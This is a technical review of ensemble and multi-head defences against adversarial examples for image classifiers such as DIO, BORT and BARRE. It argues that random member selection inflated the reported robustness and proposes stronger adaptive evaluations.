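The Square column uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5, while the other attacks use 8/255 in the maximum norm. Its percentages therefore cannot be compared with the rest of the row, but they can be compared between the two networks, since both were tested with the same Square attack. The attack lowered accuracy by 12.6 points for the single-head network and 3.2 points for DIO.

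The noise from redrawing the head for each query probably disturbed Square's search. Slight differences between the heads' scores are enough to cause this, even when the heads agree on the class. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* also notes that black-box attacks can be weak against randomised ensembles.

The clearest sign of a failed search comes from the GAIRAT networks, which have 40 heads. Square lowered the larger one's accuracy by only 0.09 points, from 81.13% to 81.04%, but lowered the single-head version's from 82.73% to 68.77%. AutoAttack lowered the larger DIO network's accuracy by 31 points, so there were many adversarial examples to find, at least at AutoAttack's budget.

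Parametric noise injection (PNI), another randomised defence in the paper, adds random noise to a network's weights and shows the same pattern. In networks trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, PNI kept 27.73% accuracy against a single gradient step, about 2 points more than the 25.31% of an undefended network. Under Square, a query-based attack, it kept 60.42%, about 44 points more than the undefended network's 15.93%. None of the four defences without randomness in that comparison gained more than 9 points under Square.

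Fang and colleagues describe DIO's gain under Square as substantial. The gain would be convincing if it remained when the attacker targeted one fixed head, or averaged the loss over all ten heads before accepting each change. An attacker who has the weights can easily run either test.

### The same pattern across training methods

DIO can accompany other forms of adversarial training. Fang and colleagues tried five methods, each on the WideResNet and on a smaller ResNet with 18 layers:

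- standard adversarial training;
- TRADES, which also trains the network to make similar predictions for an image and its perturbed version;
- AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its images during training;
- LBGAT, in which a second network trained on unaltered images guides the robust one;
- GAIRAT.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding DIO. The differences are calculated from the published accuracies of the best checkpoints.

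| Training method | Network | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ResNet-18 | +0.31 | +0.27 | +2.02 | +9.43 |
| Standard | WideResNet | +1.70 | +1.52 | +2.09 | +9.12 |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +1.21 | +10.48 |
| TRADES | WideResNet | −0.15 | −0.27 | +0.40 | +10.07 |
| AWP | ResNet-18 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +1.59 | +8.70 |
| AWP | WideResNet | +0.12 | +0.13 | +1.33 | +9.09 |
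| LBGAT | ResNet-18 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.93 | +7.39 |
| LBGAT | WideResNet | +1.12 | +1.22 | +1.26 | +7.16 |
| GAIRAT | ResNet-18 | +3.06 | +2.72 | +8.64 | +15.19 |
| GAIRAT | WideResNet | +5.98 | +5.74 | +9.45 | +12.27 |

Without GAIRAT, the average gain is 0.4 points under PGD-100, 1.4 under AutoAttack and 8.9 under Square. Fang and colleagues report a standard deviation between training runs of less than 0.5 points. Six of the ten differences under PGD-20 are smaller than 0.5 points.

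The gain under AutoAttack exceeds the gain under PGD-100 in all ten rows. DIO may be better against the other losses that AutoAttack uses, but the random draw of heads probably also weakened the suite. Fang and colleagues list FAB among its attacks, and Croce and Hein drop FAB when they test randomised models, so Fang and colleagues probably used the version for deterministic networks. In that version, a change of head can look like a stalled search and make AutoAttack's PGD shorten its steps too early. If PGD-100 faced one fixed head at a time, as the matching GAIRAT figures suggest, the draw would not have affected it.

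The GAIRAT rows have the largest gains but start from a weak baseline. With GAIRAT alone, the WideResNet reaches 40.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding DIO raises this to 49.86%, almost the same as standard adversarial training with one head (49.96%). The 67% under PGD that Fang and colleagues highlight in their text comes from this same GAIRAT and DIO network.

With AWP too, most of the gain from DIO disappeared once the single-head baseline was better trained. In the earlier version of the paper, the single-head AWP WideResNet had 51.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, and DIO raised it to 54.37%, a gain of 3.2 points. For the later version, Fang and colleagues trained AWP with the settings from its original paper. The single-head network then reached 54.23%, and the gain from DIO fell to 1.3 points. Under PGD-20, the gain fell from 1.6 points to 0.1.

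### A benefit late in training

The results at the end of training are more favourable to DIO. With standard adversarial training, networks often become less robust on new images if training continues for too long. Under AutoAttack, the single-head WideResNet fell from 49.96% at its best checkpoint to 45.88% at its last, while the ten-head DIO network fell only from 52.05% to 51.53%. DIO's advantage at the last checkpoint was 5.7 points under AutoAttack and 5.9 under PGD-20.

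This looks like a real effect, because it appears under both PGD and AutoAttack. Training several heads, or the margin loss, may slow the decline, but a designer can also avoid most of it by stopping training earlier. The difference between the best checkpoints therefore better measures what DIO adds. With TRADES, where the single-head WideResNet declined much less, the advantage at the last checkpoint was only 0.2 points under PGD-20.

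### Models trained without adversarial images

To show that diversity alone gives robustness, Fang and colleagues also trained DIO on unaltered images only. On CIFAR-10, these ResNet-18 models had the following accuracies:

| | No attack | FGSM | C&W | Transfer | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.64% | 25.31% | 29.77% | 25.31% | 15.93% |
| DIO | 94.59% | 38.57% | 41.64% | 39.92% | 45.33% |

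FGSM takes a single gradient step of length epsilon. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) looks for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the answer. The transfer attack uses FGSM images computed on the undefended network. Fang and colleagues report no PGD or AutoAttack result for these models.

A single-step attack is too weak to support the claim. TRS's cosine penalty also looked effective against one step but gave no protection against 50 steps. In the tests of BORT, an undefended WideResNet kept 8.2% accuracy against FGSM and 0% against 40 steps of PGD.

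The C&W attack was also very short. It took at most three steps, with a learning rate of 0.01, for each of nine values of the constant that balances the size of the perturbation against its success. With Adam, the optimiser this attack normally uses, each step changes the attack's internal variable by at most about 0.01, so three steps can change a pixel value by at most about 0.015, half the usual limit of 8/255. C&W has no fixed epsilon and is meant to run until it finds an adversarial example, so the result mostly reflects how far three steps could move the image.

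The transfer column gives a further reason for doubt. DIO's accuracy was 39.92% on attack images computed on the undefended network and 38.57% on those computed with DIO's own gradients, so access to the defence's weights gained the attacker only 1.4 points. For three denoising defences in the same comparison, direct access gained between 11 and 15 points. On CIFAR-100, DIO's two figures are even closer, at 19.79% and 19.13%.

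DIO's gradients therefore seem to be of little use to FGSM. One possible cause is the margin loss, which could push the scores so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient becomes uninformative on many images. Another is that FGSM computed its one gradient on a randomly drawn head. A PGD attack on the margin of the averaged scores, with at least 100 steps and several restarts, would address both problems. Until someone runs it, the results for these models provide little evidence that orthogonal heads are robust without adversarial training.

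### What the ablations isolate

The earlier version of the paper compared ten penalised heads with a single head, so it could not isolate the effect of the penalty. The models had no adversarial training, and FGSM was the only attack.

The later version corrects this. Fang and colleagues adversarially trained four ten-head ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: one with neither extra loss, one with only the orthogonality penalty, one with only the margin loss, and one with both. They attacked each network with PGD-20 and PGD-100. Each loss raised robust accuracy on its own, and the two together raised it most.

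This is the right comparison, but Fang and colleagues give the results only in a bar chart. On CIFAR-10, the full DIO method improves on a single head under PGD-20 by 0.3 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.1 points at the last one. That gain combines the effects of the extra heads, the penalty and the margin loss, so the penalty's effect must be small unless extra heads without it do harm. An effect of a few tenths of a point would be hard to tell from the variation between training runs.

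### Other datasets and extra training images

DIO makes some larger gains on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, adding it to standard adversarial training on the WideResNet raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.07% to 30.86%, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 59.87% to 55.16%. DIO combined with TRADES reaches 29.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 29.34% for TRADES combined with LBGAT. Both combinations score slightly above 60% on unaltered images, which is no worse than standard adversarial training.

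The largest improvement is on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy under PGD-20 rises from 6.81% with standard adversarial training to 22.81% with DIO. Accuracy on unaltered images also rises, from 30.65% to 46.02%. The extra heads add only 2.5% more parameters, and this 15-point rise is unlike any of the CIFAR results. The paper takes some of its comparison figures from earlier work, so differences in training may explain much of the gap. The paper reports no AutoAttack result for TinyImageNet.

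Fang and colleagues also trained TRADES networks with a million additional images from a generative model. The added images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.61% to 52.86%. Adding DIO raised it to 53.83%, a gain about a quarter as large as the gain from the images. Under PGD-100, DIO added 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it added 2.5 points under AutoAttack and 1.1 under PGD-100. On both datasets, DIO's gain was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, as in the ten comparisons above.

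### BORT's reversed attack results

Huang and colleagues report much larger gains for their defence, BORT. They give 67.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for their largest network, about seven points more than the best earlier result they cite that used no extra data.

Huang and colleagues tested networks with one, two and four branches. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

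| Network | Branches | FGSM | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack minus PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 52.0% | 51.9% | 51.5% | −0.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 55.3% | 55.9% | 59.5% | +3.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 4 | 64.7% | 59.3% | 65.8% | +6.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 | 61.1% | 55.7% | 54.1% | −1.6 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2 | 66.2% | 57.9% | 62.2% | +4.3 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 4 | 67.7% | 60.4% | 67.3% | +6.9 |

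AutoAttack should leave a model with lower accuracy than PGD does, and this holds with one branch. With two branches, AutoAttack leaves higher accuracy than PGD, and with four the gap is wider. On the four-branch WideResNet-28-10, the full AutoAttack suite reduced accuracy less than a single FGSM step did.

The likely cause is that the branch drawn during the attack often differs from the one drawn during the test. AutoAttack stops working on an image once the defence misclassifies it. With random routing, the image may have only just fooled the branch drawn then. If the evaluator runs the image through the defence again, a different branch will classify it three times in four. PGD-100 doesn't stop at the first success. Over its 100 steps it attacks each branch about 25 times, so its final image has been optimised against all four.

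The headline figure can therefore be no higher than the PGD-100 result, which is 60.4% for the largest network. This is only 0.3 points above the earlier record of 60.1% that Huang and colleagues cite, and that record was measured properly, using AutoAttack on a deterministic network.

The reported results on other datasets, 41.5% on CIFAR-100 and 59.7% on SVHN, also come from AutoAttack. On SVHN, the defence leads the best rival in the paper by one point. An error as large as the one on CIFAR-10 would put it behind that rival.

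PGD-100 is probably not close to the worst case either. Huang and colleagues found that each branch alone was much less robust than the full network, even against an attack with only 25 steps. They suggest that PGD with random routing produces "sub-optimal perturbations", because each step starts from the results of steps on other branches and the directions may conflict. If they are right, part of the gain comes from the attack's failure to find stronger perturbations.

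### What the transfer table implies

Huang and colleagues also computed PGD-100 images on one branch of the WideResNet-28-10 at a time and tested them on all four branches. They added images from a model trained with TRADES but without the orthogonality penalty. Since the defence draws each branch with equal probability, the mean of a row is the defence's expected accuracy under that attack. The paper does not report these means, so they are calculated here from its results.

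| Images computed on | Branch 0 | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Mean (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BORT branch 0 | 51.81% | 63.92% | 64.39% | 64.39% | 61.1% |
| BORT branch 1 | 67.85% | 47.54% | 67.86% | 68.04% | 62.8% |
| BORT branch 2 | 63.50% | 62.62% | 53.46% | 62.39% | 60.5% |
| BORT branch 3 | 63.66% | 62.83% | 62.91% | 52.42% | 60.5% |
| TRADES model | 51.95% | 61.58% | 62.73% | 52.84% | 57.3% |

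All four attacks on a single BORT branch beat AutoAttack's 65.8%, although each targets only a quarter of the defence. An attacker who chose the best of the four perturbations for each image would do better still, but the published averages don't show by how much.

Attacks lose strength when transferred between branches. Assuming each branch is 87.5% accurate on unaltered images, an attack lowers the accuracy of its own branch by about 36 points on average and that of the others by about 23. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the orthogonal branches protect each other, but each attack was designed to fool only one branch. DVERGE's three networks resisted transferred attacks far better, yet a single perturbation still fooled all three on most images.

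The TRADES row is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues say that the source model was trained independently of BORT and that they used it to attack the four branches. If those are BORT's branches, images from a separate network lower accuracy to 57.3%, two points below the 59.3% under white-box PGD-100. An attacker without BORT's weights would then do better than one with them, which would be a strong sign that the white-box attack was weak.

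Their discussion suggests another reading. They conclude from the row that branches 0 and 3 of the TRADES model resemble each other, which would make sense only if all four columns were branches of that model. The 51.95% would then come from attacking branch 0 with its own gradients, and the row would provide no evidence about BORT. It would show that an attack on one branch leaves 57.3% without the penalty and 60.5% to 62.8% with it, so the penalty would have reduced transfer by several points. Even so, the white-box evaluation would look weak, because PGD-100 left 58.7% on the four-branch network without the penalty and AutoAttack left 64.9%.

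The diagonal of the table shows the limit on how much of the gain an attacker could remove. The four branches average 51.3% accuracy when each faces its own attack. A single perturbation that hurt every branch that much would lower the defence to 51.3%, and no joint attack could go lower without a better attack on individual branches. PGD-100 already lowers it to 59.3%, so the random choice of branch adds between 0 and 8 points at this level of attack. For DIO with GAIRAT, the corresponding range was half a point.

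An average of 51.3% is about what ordinary networks achieved in the same study. Under PGD-100, a single-branch TRADES network kept 51.0% and standard adversarial training kept 52.5%. BORT's branches are individually no more robust than these networks, so all of its gain depends on the attacker having to fool several branches with one image.

### The penalty's share of the gain

One control experiment separates the orthogonality penalty from the branches. Huang and colleagues trained the same four-branch WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES alone:

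| | No attack | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch, TRADES | 86.6% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Four branches, TRADES, no penalty | 86.3% | 58.7% | 64.9% |
| Four branches with the penalty (BORT) | 87.5% | 59.3% | 65.8% |

Under AutoAttack, BORT gains 16.0 points over a single branch. The extra branches with random routing account for 15.1 of these points, and the penalty for 0.9. Under PGD-100, the penalty adds 0.6 points. The control, which has random routing but no penalty, has the same reversal of PGD and AutoAttack as BORT, so the reversal comes from the routing.

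A difference of 0.9 points is too small to be conclusive. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone gives each figure a standard deviation of about half a point, and the paper reports only one result per network. AutoAttack also ran into problems on both networks, perhaps to different degrees. The penalty's clearest benefit in the table is a 1.2-point rise in accuracy on unaltered images.

Routing accounts for a large share of the gain, which fits Huang and colleagues' remark that the network would be very vulnerable if attackers could differentiate through the choice of branch.

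### Repeated tries

BORT looks weaker still if the attacker can submit an image more than once. The attack on branch 1 fools that branch on 52.5% of images. On each of these, the defence has at least a one-in-four chance of drawing branch 1 and answering wrongly. It gives ten right answers in a row at most 5.6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). Its accuracy after ten tries is therefore at most

$$0.4754 + 0.5246 \times 0.056 \approx 50.5\%$$

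That is slightly below the 51.0% of the single-branch TRADES network, whose output doesn't change when the attacker repeats an input. If the attacker has unlimited tries, BORT's accuracy is at most 47.5%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advise designers to avoid randomness in white-box defences when they can. BORT's results show both problems named in that title: the random routing helps an attacker who keeps trying, and it made AutoAttack's results misleading.

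DIO should lose less to retries because its heads mostly fail on the same images. Its designers could check this from their existing results by counting the images on which all ten heads survive.

### Experiments that would settle DIO

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *DIversity via Orthogonality*, provide DIO's training code and the scripts for both adaptive attacks, so an independent evaluator would not have to start from scratch. Four experiments would answer most of the open questions:

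1. **AutoAttack without the random draw.** Averaging the weights and constants of the ten linear heads gives an ordinary single-head network. The evaluator runs AutoAttack on it and on each head separately, tests every resulting image on all ten heads, and keeps the one with the lowest expected accuracy. If DIO's advantage over the single-head WideResNet falls from 2.1 points to about 1.5, the draw was hindering AutoAttack.
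2. **Square on the exact average loss.** If the 9-point gain shrinks to one or two points, most of it came from noise.
3. **PGD on the models trained without adversarial images.** At least 100 steps on a margin loss, with restarts, would show whether orthogonal heads give any robustness by themselves. An accuracy near zero at 8/255 would mean that they do not.
4. **Repeated training with and without the penalty.** All networks need ten heads, and the first experiment supplies the attack. If runs vary by 0.5 points, five runs of each kind could detect an effect of one point. An effect of 0.3 points would take more than 20 of each.

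The evaluator should also check whether the heads are nearly identical. If they are, the name "diversity" is misleading, though the extra heads could still improve training.

### Experiments that would settle BORT

BORT most needs testing against a joint attack. Its four branches form only 15 non-empty sets, so an evaluator can attack every set, using each branch's margin and ignoring branches that already misclassify the image. For each image, the evaluator keeps the perturbation that gives the lowest expected accuracy. Running 100 steps on every set takes 3,200 branch gradients per image, which is practical for a test on 1,000 images.

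The same attack should then be run on the four-branch network without the penalty, and a full AutoAttack on each branch would show how robust it is on its own. If BORT's expected accuracy falls from 59% to about 51%, the attack has removed the entire apparent gain from random routing. If it stays near 59%, the branches protect each other against a single attempt, and the comparison with the unpenalised network would show whether orthogonality contributes to that protection.

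A transfer test from a network that is clearly separate from both four-branch models would resolve the ambiguity in the TRADES row, and would require only one more training run.

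## Estimating how much robustness diversity can add

Some of the robustness that diversity adds could survive even a perfect attack. For linear members, we can calculate exactly how much, and the calculation shows what a real network would need in order to gain the same amount.

### Ten orthogonal linear members

Suppose there are two classes and $L$ linear members whose weight vectors $w_i$ have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. On some image, every member's score favours the true class by the same margin $m$. Moving the image a Euclidean distance $t$ directly against $w_i$ lowers that member's score by $t$, so fooling one member costs $m$. To fool a set $S$ of $k$ members, the attacker has to lower all $k$ scores by $m$. The shortest perturbation that does so is

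$$\delta = -m \sum_{i \in S} w_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = m\sqrt{k}$$

The $k$ parts of this sum are at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. With a budget of $2m$, the attacker can fool four members, counting a tie as an error. For ten members, this gives:

| Defence | Distance needed to reduce accuracy to zero | Expected accuracy at a budget of $2m$ |
|---|---|---|
| One member | $m$ | 0% |
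| Ten members, one drawn at random | $3.16m$ | 60% |
| Ten members, average of scores | $3.16m$ | 100% |

An informed attacker cannot remove these gains, because the calculation already assumes the best possible perturbation. Retries still help the attacker against random selection, since the defence answers correctly ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time.

An experiment with random linear classifiers is consistent with this. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues sampled up to 14 classifiers in 128 dimensions, where random directions are nearly orthogonal, and repeated each test 1,000 times. The PGD (on the averaged loss), ARC and LCA attacks all did less damage as the number of classifiers grew.

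But a single member is a weak baseline, because the average of ten linear members is itself one linear classifier. Rescaled to unit length, this classifier has weights $\sum_i w_i/\sqrt{10}$ and margin $3.16m$, so a network with it as the only head would also keep 100% accuracy at a budget of $2m$. The gain comes from combining ten independent pieces of evidence, which doesn't require ten separate heads. Random selection does worse because it uses only one piece at a time.

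Neural networks are not linear, but an ensemble still needs to be compared with a single network of similar size. Dbouk and Shanbhag make this comparison for MRBoost, a method that trains ensembles to have large margins and averages their outputs. An MRBoost ensemble is more robust than one adversarially trained network of the same architecture, but needs about four times the computation for each prediction. They found that adversarially training a larger single network gives the same robustness for the same computation.

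### Correlated, unequal and weakened members

The assumption of orthogonal weights matters a great deal. If every pair of weight vectors has cosine $c$, with $c$ at least zero, fooling $k$ members costs

$$m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

| Cosine between members | Cost of fooling all ten | Random selection at $2m$ | Averaging at $2m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16m$ | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | $2.29m$ | 40% | 100% |
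| 0.2 | $1.89m$ | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | $1.01m$ | 0% | 0% |

A cosine of 0.2 is enough to remove all the protection at this budget. Adding members helps only up to a point, because the budget needed to fool all of them never exceeds $m/\sqrt{c}$. If the cosine is 0.25 or higher, no number of members can withstand an attack with a budget of $2m$.

The relevant cosines are between the heads' input gradients. A shared backbone can raise these cosines even when the heads' weights are exactly orthogonal, as in the two-feature example, where the gradients had a cosine of 0.98. With ten heads that similar, fooling all of them would take a perturbation only 1% larger than fooling one.

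Unequal margins also help the attacker, who can start with the weakest members. For orthogonal members, the size of the perturbation needed to fool a set is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Suppose five of the ten have a margin of $0.5m$ and five have $1.5m$, so the average is still $m$. A perturbation budget of $2m$ now fools six members, and random selection keeps 40% instead of 60%. The averaged defence is unaffected because its margin depends only on the sum of the members' margins.

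A diversity penalty can also weaken the members by steering them away from the most reliable evidence. If the penalty cuts every margin to $0.5m$, a perturbation of size $1.58m$ can fool all ten members, and both defences fall to 0%. To withstand a budget of $2m$, the average of ten orthogonal members must keep more than 63% of the original margin.

The square root also applies only to the Euclidean norm, whereas most published tests use the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel value. Suppose two heads have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a score of 1 each. Fooling one head takes a change of 1 to one pixel value, and fooling both takes a change of 1 to each. The largest change is 1 either way, so the second head adds no robustness. With weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the same scores, fooling one head takes a change of 0.5 to each pixel value, and fooling both takes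 a change of 1 to the first pixel value alone. Both pairs are orthogonal, but diversity doubles the required perturbation only for the second pair.

### Curved boundaries

In a neural network, the gradients change as the image moves, so members with orthogonal gradients at the original image may have a common weakness nearby. *TRS* gives a bound that takes this into account. It calls a member $\beta$-smooth if the loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. For a perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, the probability that both members give the attacker's chosen wrong class is at most

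$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + \bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

$\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the members' average losses on unaltered images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either member gives for the attacker's class on any unaltered image. $B$ is the greatest length of any loss gradient, and $\bar S$ is the largest cosine between the two members' gradients over all images and labels. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

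The proof uses the fact that if two members' gradients point in different directions, no single perturbation can follow both closely. At least one member's loss therefore changes slowly in the attacker's favour. This holds however the attacker found the perturbation, so the bound covers a joint attack on both members as well as an attack transferred from one to the other.

Orthogonal gradients improve this bound only modestly over parallel ones, lowering the bracket in the denominator from 2 to 1.71. As an invented example, suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 3, $\epsilon B$ is 1 and $\beta\epsilon^2$ is 0.2. The bound is then 25% for parallel gradients and 18% for orthogonal ones. If the members are less smooth and $\beta\epsilon^2$ rises to 0.7, the bound for orthogonal gradients rises to 34%. At 1.3 the denominator is negative, so there is no guarantee.

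A diversity penalty lowers the average cosine on training images, while the bound uses the largest cosine anywhere. The usual budget of 8/255 also allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, and real networks are unlikely to meet the bound's conditions for perturbations that large.

A matching lower bound on transfer rises with the smallest cosine between the gradients and loosens as the members become less smooth. Together, the two bounds explain why measured cosines can be poor predictors of transfer between members with sharply curved losses.

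On MNIST, as on CIFAR-10, the cosine penalty alone gave no protection against 50 steps of PGD. The table shows ensemble accuracy under that attack, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm.

| Training penalty | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosines only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosines, plus gradient length at the image itself | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| Cosines, plus the largest gradient length nearby (TRS) | 93.0% | 85.1% |

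None of these ensembles uses the smoothness penalty alone, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the last row's result is due to the cosine penalty. The gain also did not hold up on harder data. On CIFAR-10, MORA reduced the accuracy of eight-member TRS ensembles to less than 2% at epsilon 0.02.

### When a random draw helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag derive limits for random selection that need no assumption about smoothness or linearity. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the error rates of two members when each faces its own worst perturbation. Let $q$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Random selection beats the better member if and only if

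$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

In that case the best rule is to draw the members evenly, and the error under the best attack is $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q)$. The formula subtracts $q$ because the attacker can fool only one member at a time on the images counted in $q$, and so succeeds on them half the time.

For example, if the members have error rates of 50% and 54% and $q$ is 10%, the combined error is 47%, three points lower than the stronger member's. If $q$ were only 3%, the designer should discard the weaker member. A penalty that separates two members can therefore hurt if it weakens one more than it raises $q$.

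For more members, sorted from the lowest error rate to the highest, the limits are

$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\leq\; \eta \;\leq\; \eta_L$$

where $\eta$ is the error of the randomised defence. In principle, ten members with 50% robust accuracy each could reach 95%. That would require that no perturbation ever fools two of them.

Orthogonality does not achieve this. In the linear example with a budget of $2m$, the attacker can fool any one member on every image, so the limit is 90% accuracy, but the attacker can fool four orthogonal members at once, which reduces accuracy to 60%. Weight vectors that partly oppose each other do slightly better. Ten vectors can have pairwise cosines as low as −1/9, which would raise expected accuracy to 70%. But the ten vectors then add up to zero, so the sum of the ten scores is the same for every image, and the members cannot all be right about images from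 both classes. Members have to agree on ordinary images, which limits how much their weaknesses can differ.

The limits can also reveal a faulty evaluation. Under PGD, one of BAT's two CIFAR-10 networks kept less than 50% accuracy and the other kept none, so no choice of draw probabilities could give more than 50% accuracy under the best attack. The 61.10% measured with the averaged loss must therefore be too high.

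The upper limit on error is more reassuring, because a randomised defence is never less robust than its weakest member. Averaging the members' scores doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the attacker can make member 1 confidently wrong on half the images and member 2 confidently wrong on the other half. The average can then be wrong on every image, while choosing a member at random still gives 50% accuracy.

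### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design BARRE, which trains the members of a randomised ensemble one after another. The first member gets standard adversarial training. Each later member starts from the previous one's weights and trains on adversarial images computed against the whole ensemble, including itself. At intervals, the method attacks the ensemble, counts how often each member fails, and shifts selection probability away from those that fail most.

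The table gives robust accuracy under ARC at 8/255. The middle columns show members adversarially trained separately from different random initial weights, with nothing to encourage them to differ.

| Architecture and members | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, separate training | CIFAR-10, BARRE | CIFAR-100, one network | CIFAR-100, separate training | CIFAR-100, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
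| ResNet-20, 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.11% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% | 23.45% | 25.74% | 27.53% |
| ResNet-18, 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% | 24.15% | 26.73% | 26.93% |

BARRE improves on a single network by 2.8 to 5.4 points. Separate training alone accounts for 56% to 93% of that improvement, so most of it comes from ordinary differences between training runs. Each member of the ensemble has its own backbone, which is a more favourable setting than heads on shared features.

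A stronger attack reduces the gain. When Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested the published five-member ResNet-20 ensemble at epsilon 0.03, its accuracy was 50.6% under the averaged-loss attack, 49.9% under ARC and 46.1% under LCA. If LCA also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points from the ARC result at 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy would be about 43.5%, 1.6 points above the single network's 41.99% under ARC. This assumes that a stronger attack would not lower the single network's accuracy.

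They conclude that such mixtures often do no better than a single member's architecture trained alone. They also report that training with stronger adaptive attacks did not make the mixtures more robust.

BARRE's clearest advantage is over other ensembles. With four ResNet-18 members, it reached 52.13%, compared with 52.15% for an MRBoost ensemble that runs all four networks and averages their outputs. BARRE runs only one network per prediction, which takes 1.1 billion arithmetic operations instead of 4.4 billion.

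### Attacks aimed at one model

Some arguments for diversity imply larger gains because they assume a less informed attacker. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* studies the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. It suggests that an organisation could switch to another model in this set after an attack on the one in use.

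For linear models, the paper gives the exact effect of an attack on the best model, with weights $\hat w$. The attacker moves each image a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ against $\hat w$, and the margin of another model with weights $w$ falls by

$$\epsilon \, \|w\| \cos(w, \hat w)$$

An attack on the best model does not reduce the accuracy of a model orthogonal to it, however large the budget. In the example with ten orthogonal members, an attack of length $2m$ on one member leaves the other nine right, so a randomly selected member is right 90% of the time. An informed attacker, who targets the whole ensemble, can spread the same budget over four members and reduce this to 60%. With a budget of $3.16m$, an attacker who targets one member still fools only that member, but the informed attacker fools all ten.

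The paper also has a theorem for majority votes whose members' failures are correlated. If each of $k$ members fails with probability at most $p$, below one half, and no two failures have a correlation above $\rho$, the vote fails with probability at most

$$\frac{v}{v + \left(\frac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here $v$ is an upper limit on the variance of the share of members that fail.

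This guarantee is weak even before the attacker adapts. If $p$ is 30% and $\rho$ is 0.2, the bound stays above 51% however many members vote, although a single member fails only 30% of the time. The bound can fall below 30% only if the correlation is under about 0.08. The theorem allows any method of choosing perturbations, but $p$ and $\rho$ depend on that method, so values measured with an attack on one model don't apply to an attack on all of them. Attacking all of them may push $p$ above one half, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

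The paper cautions that no single measure of diversity guarantees robustness against every adaptive attack, and that attackers may target several models at once. It tests simultaneous attacks on up to ten small decision trees for each of six tabular datasets. The trees' accuracy rose as the attacker had to fool more of them with the same input. Searching for such inputs takes exponential time, which the paper counts as further protection.

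Neural networks offer less protection of that kind. Finding the best perturbation is still hard in the worst case, but an attacker can compute a joint gradient with one backward pass per member. If the defence selects members at random, the attacker also doesn't need to fool every one.

The paper's image experiment is closer to a multi-head defence. Ten models share a frozen backbone, and each has its own small added layers. They average 97.27% accuracy on photographs of animals. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 against one model lower its accuracy to 43.95% and that of the other nine to 61.68%. The other nine therefore lose about two thirds as much accuracy as the targeted model. Switching models would recover 17.7 points under this attack, but a joint attack could reduce that gain substantially.

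### Training against the whole ensemble

A defence is more likely to withstand an informed attacker if it was trained against one. The collaborative method of Li and colleagues trains each member on adversarial images computed against the ensemble's averaged output, and it reached 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Most earlier diversity penalties compare the members without running the attack that the finished defence will face.

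The method also directs each member to the images where the others need help. When member $a$ trains, the loss includes the squared difference between its outputs on the attacked and the unaltered image, multiplied by

$$e^{\mu |h_b - h_c|}$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that two other members give to the true class. If they agree, the factor is 1. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the factor at $\mu = 5$ is about 55. Member $a$ could decide the answer on such an image, so it learns to keep its output steady there.

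Applying the same loss to older diversity methods, all with adversarial training, raised their accuracy under AutoAttack at epsilon 0.031:

| Method | Without the added loss | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 36.05% | 42.97% |
| GAL | 34.70% | 44.15% |
| TRS | 39.06% | 45.74% |

These gains of 7 to 9 points suggest that the earlier methods missed much of the benefit of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the full method reached 27.72%, compared with 22.32% for the best rival ensemble. The comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained single-network baseline, so it doesn't separate the benefit of having several members from the benefit of a better training loss.

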